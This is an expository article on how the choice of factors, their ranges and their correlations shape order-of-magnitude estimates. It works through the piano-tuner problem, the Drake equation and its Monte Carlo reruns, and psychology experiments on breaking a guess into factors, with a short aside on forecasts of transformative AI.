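# How the choice of factors changes order-of-magnitude estimates, from the Drake equation to AI arrival dates

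## What an order-of-magnitude estimate is made of

A Fermi estimate is a rough estimate of a quantity that nobody has measured. The estimator splits the quantity into factors, guesses each one and combines the guesses. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who set his students problems of this kind. The estimator aims only to get the order of magnitude right. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 2 and 200 differ by two orders of magnitude. Astronomers have used the method since 1961 to discuss how many other civilizations the galaxy contains, and forecasters now use it to estimate when artificial intelligence will transform the economy.

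Fermi's best-known problem is to estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago. NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem*, a page for teachers, starts from a population of about 3 million. If the average family has four people, there are 750,000 families, and if one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, services 1,000 a year. Dividing 150,000 by 1,000 gives 150 tuners, which NASA suggests might be off by a factor of 2 or 3 at most.

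Plus Magazine, which covers mathematics, works the same problem and gets about 34. It also assumes that each tuner does 1,000 tunings a year, so the estimates differ only because it puts the city's total at 33,750 tunings a year instead of 150,000. Plus Magazine is fairly sure that the true number of tuners lies between 10 and 100, and NASA's margin of error puts it at 50 or more, so each estimate falls outside the other's range. NASA's version also goes straight from pianos to tunings, which assumes that every owner calls a tuner exactly once a year. Someone who included the number of tunings per piano as a factor, and guessed one every two years, would get 75.

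The usual scoring standard is loose enough to allow most of this. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025), a study of how language models handle such problems, reports that contestants at the Fermi Science Olympiads get full points for an answer in the same order of magnitude as the reference answer. They lose a third of the points if they are one order of magnitude off.

### Why logarithms help

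Fermi estimates mostly multiply and divide, and the contribution of each factor is easier to see on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, log(a × b) = log a + log b, and division into subtraction. For the piano tuners, the logarithms of 3 million people, four to a family, one piano to five families and 1,000 pianos per tuner give

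6.48 − 0.60 − 0.70 − 3.00 = 2.18,

and ten to the power 2.18 is about 150.

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, one order of magnitude is one unit, and doubling any factor adds 0.30 to the estimate. A guess that is twice the true value therefore cancels another that is half the true value. This is a large part of why Fermi estimates are often more accurate than the individual guesses would suggest, but it depends on having errors in both directions. If an estimate multiplies seven factors and each guess is twice the true value, the result is 128 times too high, or about two orders of magnitude.

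### The Drake equation

Seven is the number of factors in the most famous Fermi estimate. In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake was organizing a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, about the search for signals from other civilizations, and it needed an agenda. Drake (2010) recalls listing what the participants would have to know, and then noticing that the items, multiplied together, gave the number of civilizations there were to find:

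N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. The table defines the seven factors and lists the values Drake gave an interviewer half a century later in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*.

| Factor | Meaning | Drake's later value |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 10 |
| fp | Fraction of those stars that have planets | 0.8 |
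| ne | Planets per such system that could support life | 3 |
| fl | Fraction of those planets on which life emerges | 1 |
| fi | Fraction of those on which life evolves intelligence | 1 |
| fc | Fraction of those whose intelligent creatures can communicate across space | 1 |
| L | Years for which such a civilization remains detectable | 10,000 |

The participants at Green Bank put in their best guesses and found that the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1, so N was about equal to L. Drake's later values for the same six factors multiply to 24, which would make N 240,000. Yet he told the interviewer that 10,000 civilizations was a plausible figure, which is more than an order of magnitude lower.

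Astronomers can use factors other than these seven. The star formation rate, for instance, can itself be a Fermi estimate. CUNY's *The Drake Equation and the Fermi Paradox*, a textbook chapter, divides 100 billion stars by a galactic age of 10 billion years to get 10 stars a year, then suggests a more cautious 1 a year to allow for different types of star. Drake's original agenda item covered only "good suns", stars that shine steadily for long enough. Molina Molina (2019), in *Searching for a standard Drake equation*, objects that this mixes a count with a selection criterion. Some versions of the equation include the criterion as a separate fraction and others do not, so there is no canonical Drake equation. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, describe a version that starts with the total number of stars and replaces L with a fraction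 of time.

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, shorten the Drake equation to two factors. Its first six factors together amount to a birth rate, the number of communicating civilizations that arise each year, so they write N as that birth rate multiplied by a lifetime. They admit that a two-factor equation is much less useful for organizing a conference, but they see an advantage in not having to argue over which steps toward intelligence deserve their own factor.

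When people wanted to add factors to his equation, Drake's standard answer was that the existing ones already included them. Algebraically, this is right. For example, fi can be split into the fraction of living worlds that evolve multicellular life and the fraction of those that go on to evolve intelligence. The product stays the same as long as the two new guesses multiply to the old one, but people's guesses may not.

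### Single values, ranges and simulation

A point estimate gives a factor a single number, which can hide a lot of reasoning. To estimate L, Drake imagined that 99 civilizations in 100 stay detectable for 70 years, while one in 100 transmits on purpose for a billion years. The ordinary average is then 10 million years, nearly all of it due to the one percent. Drake disliked an answer that depended on one speculative outlier, so he used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, and reported 10,000 years, although the figures in his example give about 80. But multiplying a birth rate by a lifetime gives the number of civilizations alive at once only if the lifetime is the ordinary average, so with the geometric mean the product no longer represents that number.

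The alternative is to give each factor a probability distribution over a range. For a factor that might lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, a common choice is the log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude in the range the same probability. Baak and Snoek take their ranges from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) and let L run log-uniformly from 100 years to 10 billion. Each of the eight orders of magnitude has a probability of one eighth, and the median is a million years. A uniform distribution over the same range would put 90 percent of the probability above a billion years, which is a strong assumption to make unintentionally. Even with the log-uniform distribution, the mean is about 540 million years, more than 500 times the median, because the largest values dominate the average.

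The lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The middle orders of magnitude are the most likely, and the probability falls off on both sides. It comes up often because of the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent random quantities tends toward a bell curve. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a long product of independent factors tends toward a lognormal distribution even if nobody knows the distributions of the factors. According to Kipping and Lewis, the form of the Drake equation implies this before anyone supplies a number. But seven factors do not make a very long product, and if one factor has a far wider range than the others, the distribution of the answer mostly takes the shape of that factor's distribution. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) treats N as a mean, so uncertainty about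 N is uncertainty about an average, and the actual number of civilizations at any moment varies around it.

Most authors find the distribution of the answer by Monte Carlo simulation. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes the procedure for the Drake equation. The researcher chooses a distribution for each factor, draws a random value from each, and multiplies the values to get one possible N. Repeating the draw and multiplication many times shows how likely each size of N is.

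A small example shows what this adds to multiplying the extremes. Suppose an estimate has three factors, each log-uniform over one order of magnitude. The lowest and highest possible answers are three orders apart, but two thirds of the draws land in the middle order, because three high values or three low ones rarely occur together. The two-thirds figure holds only if the factors are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, each of the three orders gets a third of the draws, so answers in the lowest and highest orders become twice as common. Drake thought his factors "utterly independent", and Baak and Snoek likewise sample them without correlations. Independence is an assumption about how the factors combine, so choosing each range carefully doesn't test it.

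### Structure and parameters

An estimator chooses which factors to list, how to combine them, and what value or range to give each. The first two choices set the structure of the estimate, and the third sets its parameters. In *Climate nonlinearities*, Cael (2022) describes parameter uncertainty as doubt about what numbers to plug into the equations, and structural uncertainty as doubt about what equations to use.

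Statisticians have long complained that analysts neglect uncertainty about structure. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, observes that analysts routinely report parameter uncertainty but tend to pick a single best structure and proceed as if they knew it to be correct. The resulting ranges are often too narrow. The meaning of a parameter also depends on the structure. If one astronomer counts every rocky planet at the right temperature in ne and another counts only near-copies of Earth, their values of fl are not comparable.

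Either the choice of model or the numbers put into it can be the larger source of uncertainty. Cael compared six versions of a simple equation for global temperature and found that the choice among them widened the projections far more than uncertainty about the numbers within the best-supported version. Cael also allows that structural uncertainty could be negligible in other climate models. In an example from Draper, the inputs mattered more. In 1980 a working group at Stanford ran ten economic models of the oil price under twelve sets of assumptions about supply, demand and growth. Under the group's main set of assumptions, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39, and Draper calculates that their disagreement implied a 90 percent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13, well outside that range, but one of the other eleven sets of assumptions gave results fairly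 close to what happened.

### Transformative AI and the claim at issue

The same choices arise in forecasts of transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines it as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of its more concrete tests is whether AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that earned over half of the world's wages in 2016. *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser) reports that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. Forecasters often substitute a narrower milestone that is easier to recognize, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers.

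Nobody has yet seen AI cause such a transition, so there are no past cases to count. Karnofsky criticized expert surveys for collecting off-the-cuff dates from people who had not broken the question into smaller pieces. These pieces are often growth rates that multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

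Two comparisons can test the claim that the choice of factors changes estimates like these more than the values do. The first keeps the list of factors fixed and varies the values across the ranges that informed people would defend. The second keeps the method of choosing values fixed and varies the list among those that informed people actually use. The claim holds for a given estimate if changing the list shifts the answer by more orders of magnitude, or a forecast date by more years, than changing the values does. It fails if the values shift the answer more, or if the rival lists all give about the same answer.

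Every such test faces the difficulty that leaving a factor out of a product has the same effect as setting it to 1. NASA's piano calculation can be read as omitting the number of tunings per piano or as setting it to one a year. Drake gave fl, fi and fc the value 1, so he in effect used an equation with four factors. Part of any disagreement can therefore be counted as a difference in structure or in parameters, depending on who classifies it.

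## The arithmetic of adding or leaving out a factor

Leaving a factor out of a product is the same as setting it to exactly 1, with no uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale, the missing factor adds 0 to both the estimate and the width of its range. (Leaving a term out of a sum is the same as setting it to 0.) Sandberg and colleagues object to single numbers in the Drake equation because they imply complete certainty about quantities that nobody knows well. Leaving out a factor implies the same certainty that its value is 1, though the estimator may never have thought about it.

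An estimator can also treat uncertainty about a model's structure as uncertainty about a parameter. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) does this in a calculation of how much water farmers withdraw to irrigate wheat. The calculation uses the rate at which a reference crop, usually grass or alfalfa, loses water to the air. Hydrologists have about 50 equations for this rate, and two of the most common can give results that differ by a factor of 2 or more. Puy and colleagues added a parameter that picked the equation at random in each run, and the results were much more uncertain than with either of the two equations alone. This method accounts only for the equations on the list.

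Astronomers also move uncertainty from one factor to another. Sandberg and colleagues found arguments for values of ne, the number of habitable planets per system, from below 10⁻¹² to above 1. They attribute much of this range to disagreement about which requirements for life belong in ne and which belong in fl, the fraction of those planets on which life emerges. They count nearly any rocky planet in a star's habitable zone as habitable, which reduces the uncertainty in ne from more than twelve orders of magnitude to about two. The remaining requirements move to fl, so the narrower range reflects no new knowledge about life. Combining one author's strict ne with another's fl, meant for a looser ne, gives a wrong answer because it counts some requirements twice. The opposite combination is also wrong because it omits some requirements.

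### How errors grow in a product

Suppose an estimate multiplies seven independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3. This means that the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between a third of the guess and three times the guess. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each factor then has a standard deviation of 0.477, the logarithm of 3. When independent quantities add, so do the squares of their standard deviations, and the total uncertainty is

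√(0.477² + 0.477² + … + 0.477²) = 0.477 × √7 = 1.26,

which is a factor of about 18. Independent errors partly cancel, but not enough to keep the answer within an order of magnitude. If the estimator knows each of the seven factors only to within a factor of 10, the total uncertainty is a factor of about 440. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, makes this point about the Drake equation: the product of seven rough estimates is not an order-of-magnitude estimate.

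When each of the seven factors is uncertain by a factor of 3, moving one value by its own uncertainty changes the answer threefold. Leaving out a factor whose true value is 0.01 makes the answer a hundred times too high. The seven guesses could cause an error that large if one were too high by more than four standard deviations, or if each were too high by a factor of 1.9. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 6 percent chance that the guesses together make the answer at least a hundred times too high.

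This comparison supports the claim that the list of factors matters more than their values, but only because the missing factor is so small. Omitting a factor of 0.5 only doubles the answer, which is a smaller change than moving any one listed value by its uncertainty. An omission changes the answer more than the uncertainty of a single listed factor does when the missing value is below one third, and more than the combined uncertainty of all seven when it is below about one eighteenth.

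The factor of 18 also depends on independence. If every pair of factors has the same correlation ρ, the total uncertainty of n factors with standard deviation σ is

σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

For the seven factors, this gives:

| Correlation between each pair | Total uncertainty (a factor of) |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6 |
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 335 |
| 1 | 2,187 |

A correlation of 0.2 is weak, but seven factors form 21 pairs, and together their correlations raise the uncertainty fourfold. Errors can be correlated because the estimator is generally optimistic about the subject, or because the estimator uses the same mistaken fact in several places. In a ratio, correlated errors reduce the uncertainty, since a mistake that doubles both the numerator and the denominator cancels.

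Negative correlations are common too. An astronomer with a strict definition of a habitable planet will estimate a low ne and should estimate a high fl. Someone who collects both values from many astronomers and treats them as independent will overstate the uncertainty of the product.

### The asymmetry of fractions

Many factors in Fermi estimates are fractions, which cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. On a logarithmic scale, they therefore have an upper limit but no lower limit. Suppose one astronomer gives fl a log-uniform distribution from 0.1 to 1, and a second thinks it might be as low as 0.001. The second astronomer is only less certain, but because the range can widen only downward, its midpoint moves down. For a log-uniform distribution from a to 1, the median is √a and the mean is (1 − a)/ln(1/a), where ln is the natural logarithm.

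| Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 to 1 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| 0.000001 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.072 |

Going from the first range to the second cuts the median tenfold but the mean only about 2.7 times. The mean falls less because values between 0.1 and 1 still have a third of the probability and contribute 90 percent of the mean. If an estimator widens the ranges of three independent fractions in this way, the median answer falls a thousandfold and the mean about twentyfold. Two people with the same list of factors can therefore get very different answers because one is more cautious about the lower limits, which counts against the claim that the list matters more than the values.

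Because a fraction cannot exceed 1, leaving one out can make a product too high but never too low, whereas a guess for a listed factor can err in either direction. The errors from missing fractions multiply, so they can be large even when each fraction is close to 1. If an estimator overlooks ten requirements and each has an 80 percent chance of being met, the answer is about nine times too high. If the missing fractions belong in a denominator, the answer is too low instead. Some missing factors are not fractions of a whole. The number of tunings a piano needs each year could be 2 as easily as one half, so leaving it out could shift the answer either way.

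### Omission error and propagated error

Adding a factor removes the omission error, which is the error from leaving that factor out. But it also increases the propagated error, which is the error that comes from the values of the listed factors, because the new factor's value is one more guess.

Whether adding a factor reduces the error depends on the factor. Suppose that the seven-factor estimate lacks an eighth factor whose true value is 0.01, and that the estimator could guess it only to within a factor of 10. Without the eighth factor, the estimate has a fixed error of 2 orders of magnitude as well as the random error of 1.26, so the typical error is √(2² + 1.26²) = 2.37, or a factor of about 230. Including the eighth factor, even with such a poor guess, reduces the typical error to √(1.26² + 1²) = 1.61, or a factor of about 41.

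But if the true value is 0.5 and the estimator can guess it to within a factor of 3, the typical error is a factor of about 20 without the eighth factor and about 22 with it, so leaving it out is slightly better. If the guesses are independent and unbiased, adding a factor helps when the typical error of its guess is smaller than the distance between its true value and 1, both measured in orders of magnitude. Estimators do not know the true value, but they can often judge whether it is likely to be close to 1. They can also move an unreliable guess partway toward 1.

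The stated uncertainty is a poor guide to this choice. In the example with 0.01, adding the eighth factor raises the stated uncertainty from 18-fold to 41-fold but lowers the typical error from 230-fold to 41-fold. The seven-factor estimate looked more precise only because it left out the uncertainty in the missing factor.

Ecologists call this trade-off the O'Neill conjecture, after Robert V. O'Neill, who studied errors in ecological models in the 1970s. Adding processes to a model reduces the bias that comes from leaving them out, but each added process needs measured parameters, and the errors in those measurements carry through to the result. The total error should therefore be smallest at some intermediate level of detail. Statisticians and machine learning researchers call the same idea the bias-variance trade-off.

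How quickly the propagated error grows depends on how the factors combine. In *Analysis of parameter error in a nonlinear model*, Mankin, O'Neill and Gardner (1980) randomly drew the parameters of a two-variable model from narrow ranges around their expected values. The relative spread of the output was up to ten times that of the parameters. In a plain product of independent, equally uncertain factors, error grows with the square root of the number of factors, so a tenfold increase would take about a hundred of them. Mankin and colleagues also set limits on the model's acceptable behavior at four points in time. Applying these limits reduced the total error and showed that the parameters were correlated. Someone making an estimate can similarly reject combinations of guesses that imply something known to be false.

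Puy and colleagues looked for a general relation between a model's detail and its uncertainty. They count the parameters that noticeably affect the model's output, and work out how many parameters at a time must interact to account for nearly all of the output's variance. They call these two numbers the model's effective dimensions. In more than two million randomly generated models, uncertainty tended to rise with both. But a model could gain parameters without becoming more uncertain if its interactions did not also become more complicated.

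One of Puy and colleagues' practical examples is a model of radioactive waste leaking from a repository into a buffer, then into the surrounding rock, and finally into drinking water. The number of influential parameters rises from one to two, then five, then six. Uncertainty increases at each stage, most sharply between the buffer and the rock. They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people eventually receive. In an epidemic model, by contrast, adding vaccination barely changed the uncertainty, and only a more elaborate version with several vaccination strategies was clearly more uncertain.

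For Fermi estimates, the size of this effect depends on the scale. Puy and colleagues measure uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio is 1.5 for one lognormal factor with threefold uncertainty and 68 for the product of seven such factors. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the standard deviation rises from 0.477 to 1.26. The interactions between factors also disappear on this scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms.

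Puy and colleagues study models that nobody can check against data. They can measure how much added detail widens the range, but not how much it reduces the error from leaving that detail out, so the wider range may still be closer to the truth.

### Experiments on breaking a guess into factors

Psychologists can measure the accuracy of estimates by asking questions whose answers are in an almanac. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, divided 151 people at random into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970. The other estimated the factors of the same quantities. Splitting the question made the answers more accurate, especially where people knew little about the subject.

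MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, asked 16 questions of this kind, such as how many people work in American hospitals, and gave five groups different amounts of help. One group had no help. A second listed the factors it thought relevant before guessing, and a third also estimated each one. A fourth received a ready-made list of factors to estimate, and a fifth also received instructions for combining them. Accuracy and agreement generally improved as the help became more structured.

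MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalyzed both experiments because they suspected that the benefit was limited to certain questions. They measured error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. From the 1988 data, they picked six questions that had very large answers and wide disagreement among people's estimates, including the amounts of mail, gasoline and cigarettes. For these, a full set of factors and instructions reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. For five questions with smaller answers and little disagreement, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. The selection probably exaggerates the contrast, since people tend to disagree most on the questions they answer badly.

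Experts also make mistakes with large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the 1975 paper gave the number of cards sent to a radio station in a contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Later authors repeated the mistake without questioning it.

For their own experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or through factors. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios for each of the ten questions.

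| Quantity | True value | Direct guess | Guess from factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
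| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Breaking the problem into factors improved five of the six estimates of large numbers and worsened three of the four estimates of small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large numbers as roughly twentyfold, but they calculate this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing is more natural for ratios and gives a typical improvement of three to four times. For the small numbers, the typical error grew by a factor of just under 1.5. Results varied widely, from an estimate of car accidents that became 50 times more accurate to one of Argentine immigrants that became almost ten times less accurate.

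Breaking the immigrant question into factors failed for reasons that the arithmetic predicts. People disagreed about each factor as much as they disagreed about the total, and their errors were not independent. Even with independent errors, four factors that are each as uncertain as the total would double the width of the range. The middle half of the direct guesses spanned 1 order of magnitude, and the middle half of the guesses from factors spanned 2.14. The experimenters had also expected everyone to know the US population, but the median estimate of it on this question was off by a factor of about 2. For wheat, the factors were easier to guess than the total, and using them narrowed the middle half of the guesses from 3.30 orders of magnitude to 0.89.

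When people estimated the number of car accidents, using factors made their answers more accurate but also more spread out. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, so most people were far below the true figure of 24.1 million. With factors, the middle half ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million, a range that is wider even on a logarithmic scale but includes the true figure. Judging the two methods by how closely people agreed would therefore have favored the less accurate one.

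MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a question only when its answer is both very uncertain and very large, and when the factors are easier to guess than the whole. Baron (1991), in *When does algorithmic decomposition help?*, expects splitting to help people whose thinking is otherwise poor, but warns that it may hinder those whose thinking is adequate. MacGregor later reviewed 15 tests from three studies and found that splitting reduced error by 42 percent when uncertainty was high, according to Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) in *Forecasting Principles*.

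Splitting a question does much less to correct overconfidence. In the 1994 experiment, people who guessed directly expected 38.9 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, and 10.9 percent were. People who used factors expected 32.6 percent and got 9.0 percent. Connolly and Dean found similar overconfidence with sums when they asked advanced programming students how long software projects would take, both as a whole and task by task. Almost half of the actual times fell in the most extreme 1 percent of the students' ranges, and dividing the projects into tasks made no difference.

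All these experiments compare a split question with an unsplit one. They provide little evidence on which of two lists of factors is better, because the experimenters usually supplied a single list. In *Creating algorithms as an aid to judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to build their own lists to check an answer they had been given. The trainees could produce complete and useful lists, but false beliefs about the facts could still seriously bias their estimates, so the values they gave the factors caused more problems than the structure of their lists.

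*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends that estimators who cannot decide between two lists use both and combine the results. People seem inclined to do this anyway. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment in which people who had estimated a quantity by two methods usually settled on a value in between. For Chicago's piano tuners, averaging the logarithms of 34 and 150 gives an estimate of about 71. Averaging is most useful when one list's answer is too high and the other's too low. If both lists leave out the same small fraction, both answers and their average will be too high.

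## Ranges in place of single numbers in the Drake equation

With hundreds of billions of stars in the galaxy, even a small chance of intelligent life around each one implies many civilizations, some of them old enough to have left visible traces. Astronomers have found no sign of any, and this apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from putting single numbers into the Drake equation. They multiplied the same seven factors as Drake but gave each one a range. Their calculation and later reruns show how much the answer can change even when the list of factors stays the same.

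### What single numbers hide

Sandberg and colleagues begin with an invented example in which the chance of a civilization arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting each factor to its average of 0.1 gives one chance in a billion per star, or 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars. The probability that such a galaxy is empty is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time. The average number of civilizations is 100 either way, but with ranges, a few very high products pull the average well above the median, which is only about 9.

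Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post about the paper, gives a simpler case in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

For a first estimate with real numbers, Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published calculations of N, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew each factor from its published values. The median was 100 civilizations, but 30 percent of the results were below 1 and 10 percent were below 10⁻¹⁰. They took N below 1 to mean that we are alone in the galaxy, and N below 10⁻¹⁰ to mean that we are alone in the observable universe, which has more than ten billion times as many stars.

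### A rate for the origin of life

For their main estimate, they chose the ranges themselves.

| Factor | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| R* | 1 to 100 stars a year | 2 |
| fp | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| ne | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| fl | Calculated from a rate | See below |
| fi | 0.001 to 1 | 3 |
| fc | 0.01 to 1 | 2 |
| L | 100 to 10 billion years | 8 |

All the ranges in the table are log-uniform. Those for fi and fc follow the published estimates. The range for L stops at 10 billion years because the galaxy has not existed long enough for longer lifetimes to raise the number of civilizations. The product of the six factors other than fl has a median of about 3,000 and possible values from 10⁻⁵ to 10¹².

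Sandberg and colleagues treat fl, the fraction of habitable planets on which life emerges, differently. They calculate it as

fl = 1 − exp(−λVt),

where λ is the rate at which life begins per unit of volume and time, V is the volume of suitable material on a planet, and t is the time available. The product λVt is the average number of times that life should begin on one planet. If these events happen at random, the probability of none is exp(−λVt), and the formula gives the probability of at least one. When λVt is 0.001, about one planet in a thousand develops life. When it is 1, 63 percent do, and when it is 10, nearly all do.

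The time t ranges over about three orders of magnitude, from 10 million to 10 billion years. The low end applies if life can begin only during a rare geological period. The volume V ranges over at least 20 orders of magnitude, because the right chemistry might occur throughout an ocean or only in a thin film near a source of heat.

The rate λ is far more uncertain, because the time needed to find a molecule by random search grows exponentially with the molecule's size. RNA has four bases, so if life needs one particular RNA sequence, the chance of forming it at random is one in 10³⁰ for a sequence of 50 bases and one in 10¹⁸¹ for a sequence of 300. If the length is uncertain by a factor of six, the chance is therefore uncertain by about 150 orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar argument from proteins, which would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to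 fold by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected for those that do, and nobody knows whether chemistry before life had a comparable shortcut.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" combines the uncertainties in λ, V and t into a lognormal distribution for λVt with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so two standard deviations on either side of the median span 200 orders. The paper had little basis for choosing the median and set it at 1, a high rate that makes its argument harder to support.

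A distribution this wide leaves only about a 2 percent chance that fl is between 0.01 and 0.99. Under it, life begins on either almost every habitable planet or almost none, with roughly equal probability. Kipping and Lewis find a similar shape in their two-factor version. If the ratio of civilizations' birth rate to their death rate is log-uniform, the galaxy is most likely either nearly full or nearly empty.

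The resulting mean of N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues put the probability that we are alone at 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. The galaxy figure is the share of draws in which N is below 1. Half the draws have λVt below 1. The remaining factors bring N below 1 in about a tenth of the other half, which adds 5 percentage points. They also raise N to at least 1 in some of the first half, which subtracts 3 points and gives 52 percent.

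Most of the uncertainty comes from fl. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the probabilities fell only to 41 and 32 percent.

### The reruns

The debate over whether this dissolves the paradox soon turned to fl. In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on December 12, 2020, Fodor (2020) objected that Sandberg and colleagues had modeled fl differently from every other factor without a clear justification. Fodor first reran their main model and got 47 percent for the galaxy and 26 percent for the universe.

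Lumina, a company that makes modeling software, rebuilt the model independently and got 48 percent for the galaxy. Its analysts read the original code but could not explain the difference from 52 percent. Baak and Snoek later got 48 and 26 percent.

The likely explanation is a difference in units. Lumina gives the natural logarithm of λVt a standard deviation of 50, which is about 22 orders of magnitude. A direct calculation with 22 orders gives about 48 percent for the galaxy and 27 percent for the universe, while 50 orders gives about 52 and 39 percent. Fodor probably did the same as Lumina, as did Baak and Snoek, since their results match the narrower distribution. The same choice would also explain why Fodor got 28 and 15 percent, instead of 41 and 32, when only fl was uncertain.

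Fodor then changed the inputs.

| Version | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, Sandberg and colleagues | 52% | 38% |
| Main model, rerun by Fodor | 47% | 26% |
| The same, with fl log-uniform like fi | 50% | 0.004% |
| Log-uniform ranges from the literature | 96% | 51% |
| Fodor's preferred inputs | 6% | About 0% |

In the version that models fl like fi, Fodor took a log-uniform range from the literature, ignoring a few outliers. The median N of 1 implies that this range ran from about 10⁻⁷ to 1. The preferred inputs put fl between 0.01 and 1 and make several other factors more favorable, partly by counting habitable moons.

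Modeling fl the same way as fi barely changed the galaxy figure but cut the universe figure more than six-thousandfold. We are alone in the universe only if N is below 10⁻¹⁰. Since the other six factors have a product of at least 10⁻⁵, fl must be below 10⁻⁵, and usually far below it. The lognormal rate often makes fl that small, but if fl has a lower limit of 10⁻⁷, N falls below 10⁻¹⁰ only when nearly every factor is close to the bottom of its range.

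The two models agree about the galaxy partly by luck. In the original model, N is below 1 mainly because life almost never begins. In Fodor's version, life typically begins on one planet in 3,000, which happens to cancel the 3,000 civilizations that the other factors would give if life began on every planet. If the range for fl had stopped at 10⁻⁴, the galaxy figure would have been about 32 percent.

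### Structure or parameter?

In the seven-factor equation, fl has the same place and meaning in both versions and only its distribution changes, so the change is one of parameter values. But Sandberg and colleagues had also replaced fl with three new factors and an exponential function, and Fodor removed these, which looks like a change of structure.

Changing the formula and the width of the range one at a time separates their effects. Keeping the formula and its median rate, but reducing the standard deviation of λVt from 50 orders of magnitude to 3, lowers the probability of being alone to roughly a quarter for the galaxy and 0.02 percent for the universe. Dropping the formula and making fl log-uniform from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 raises the universe figure above 85 percent. The width of the range determines the universe figure with or without the formula, so this case is an effect of parameter values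 and counts against the claim that the list of factors matters more than their values.

However, the formula influenced which values seemed reasonable. People who guess fl directly tend to think of ordinary fractions, while estimating a rate per volume and time leads them to consider chemistry, where differences of a hundred orders of magnitude are conceivable.

Lumina's second version of the model splits one factor into three, giving t, V and λ separate log-uniform ranges, and the probability that we are alone in the galaxy rises from 48 to 84 percent. Nearly all of this increase comes from the lower median of λVt, which falls from 1 to about 10⁻⁷⁰, rather than from the split itself. With the same widths centered on 1, the probability would be about 53 percent.

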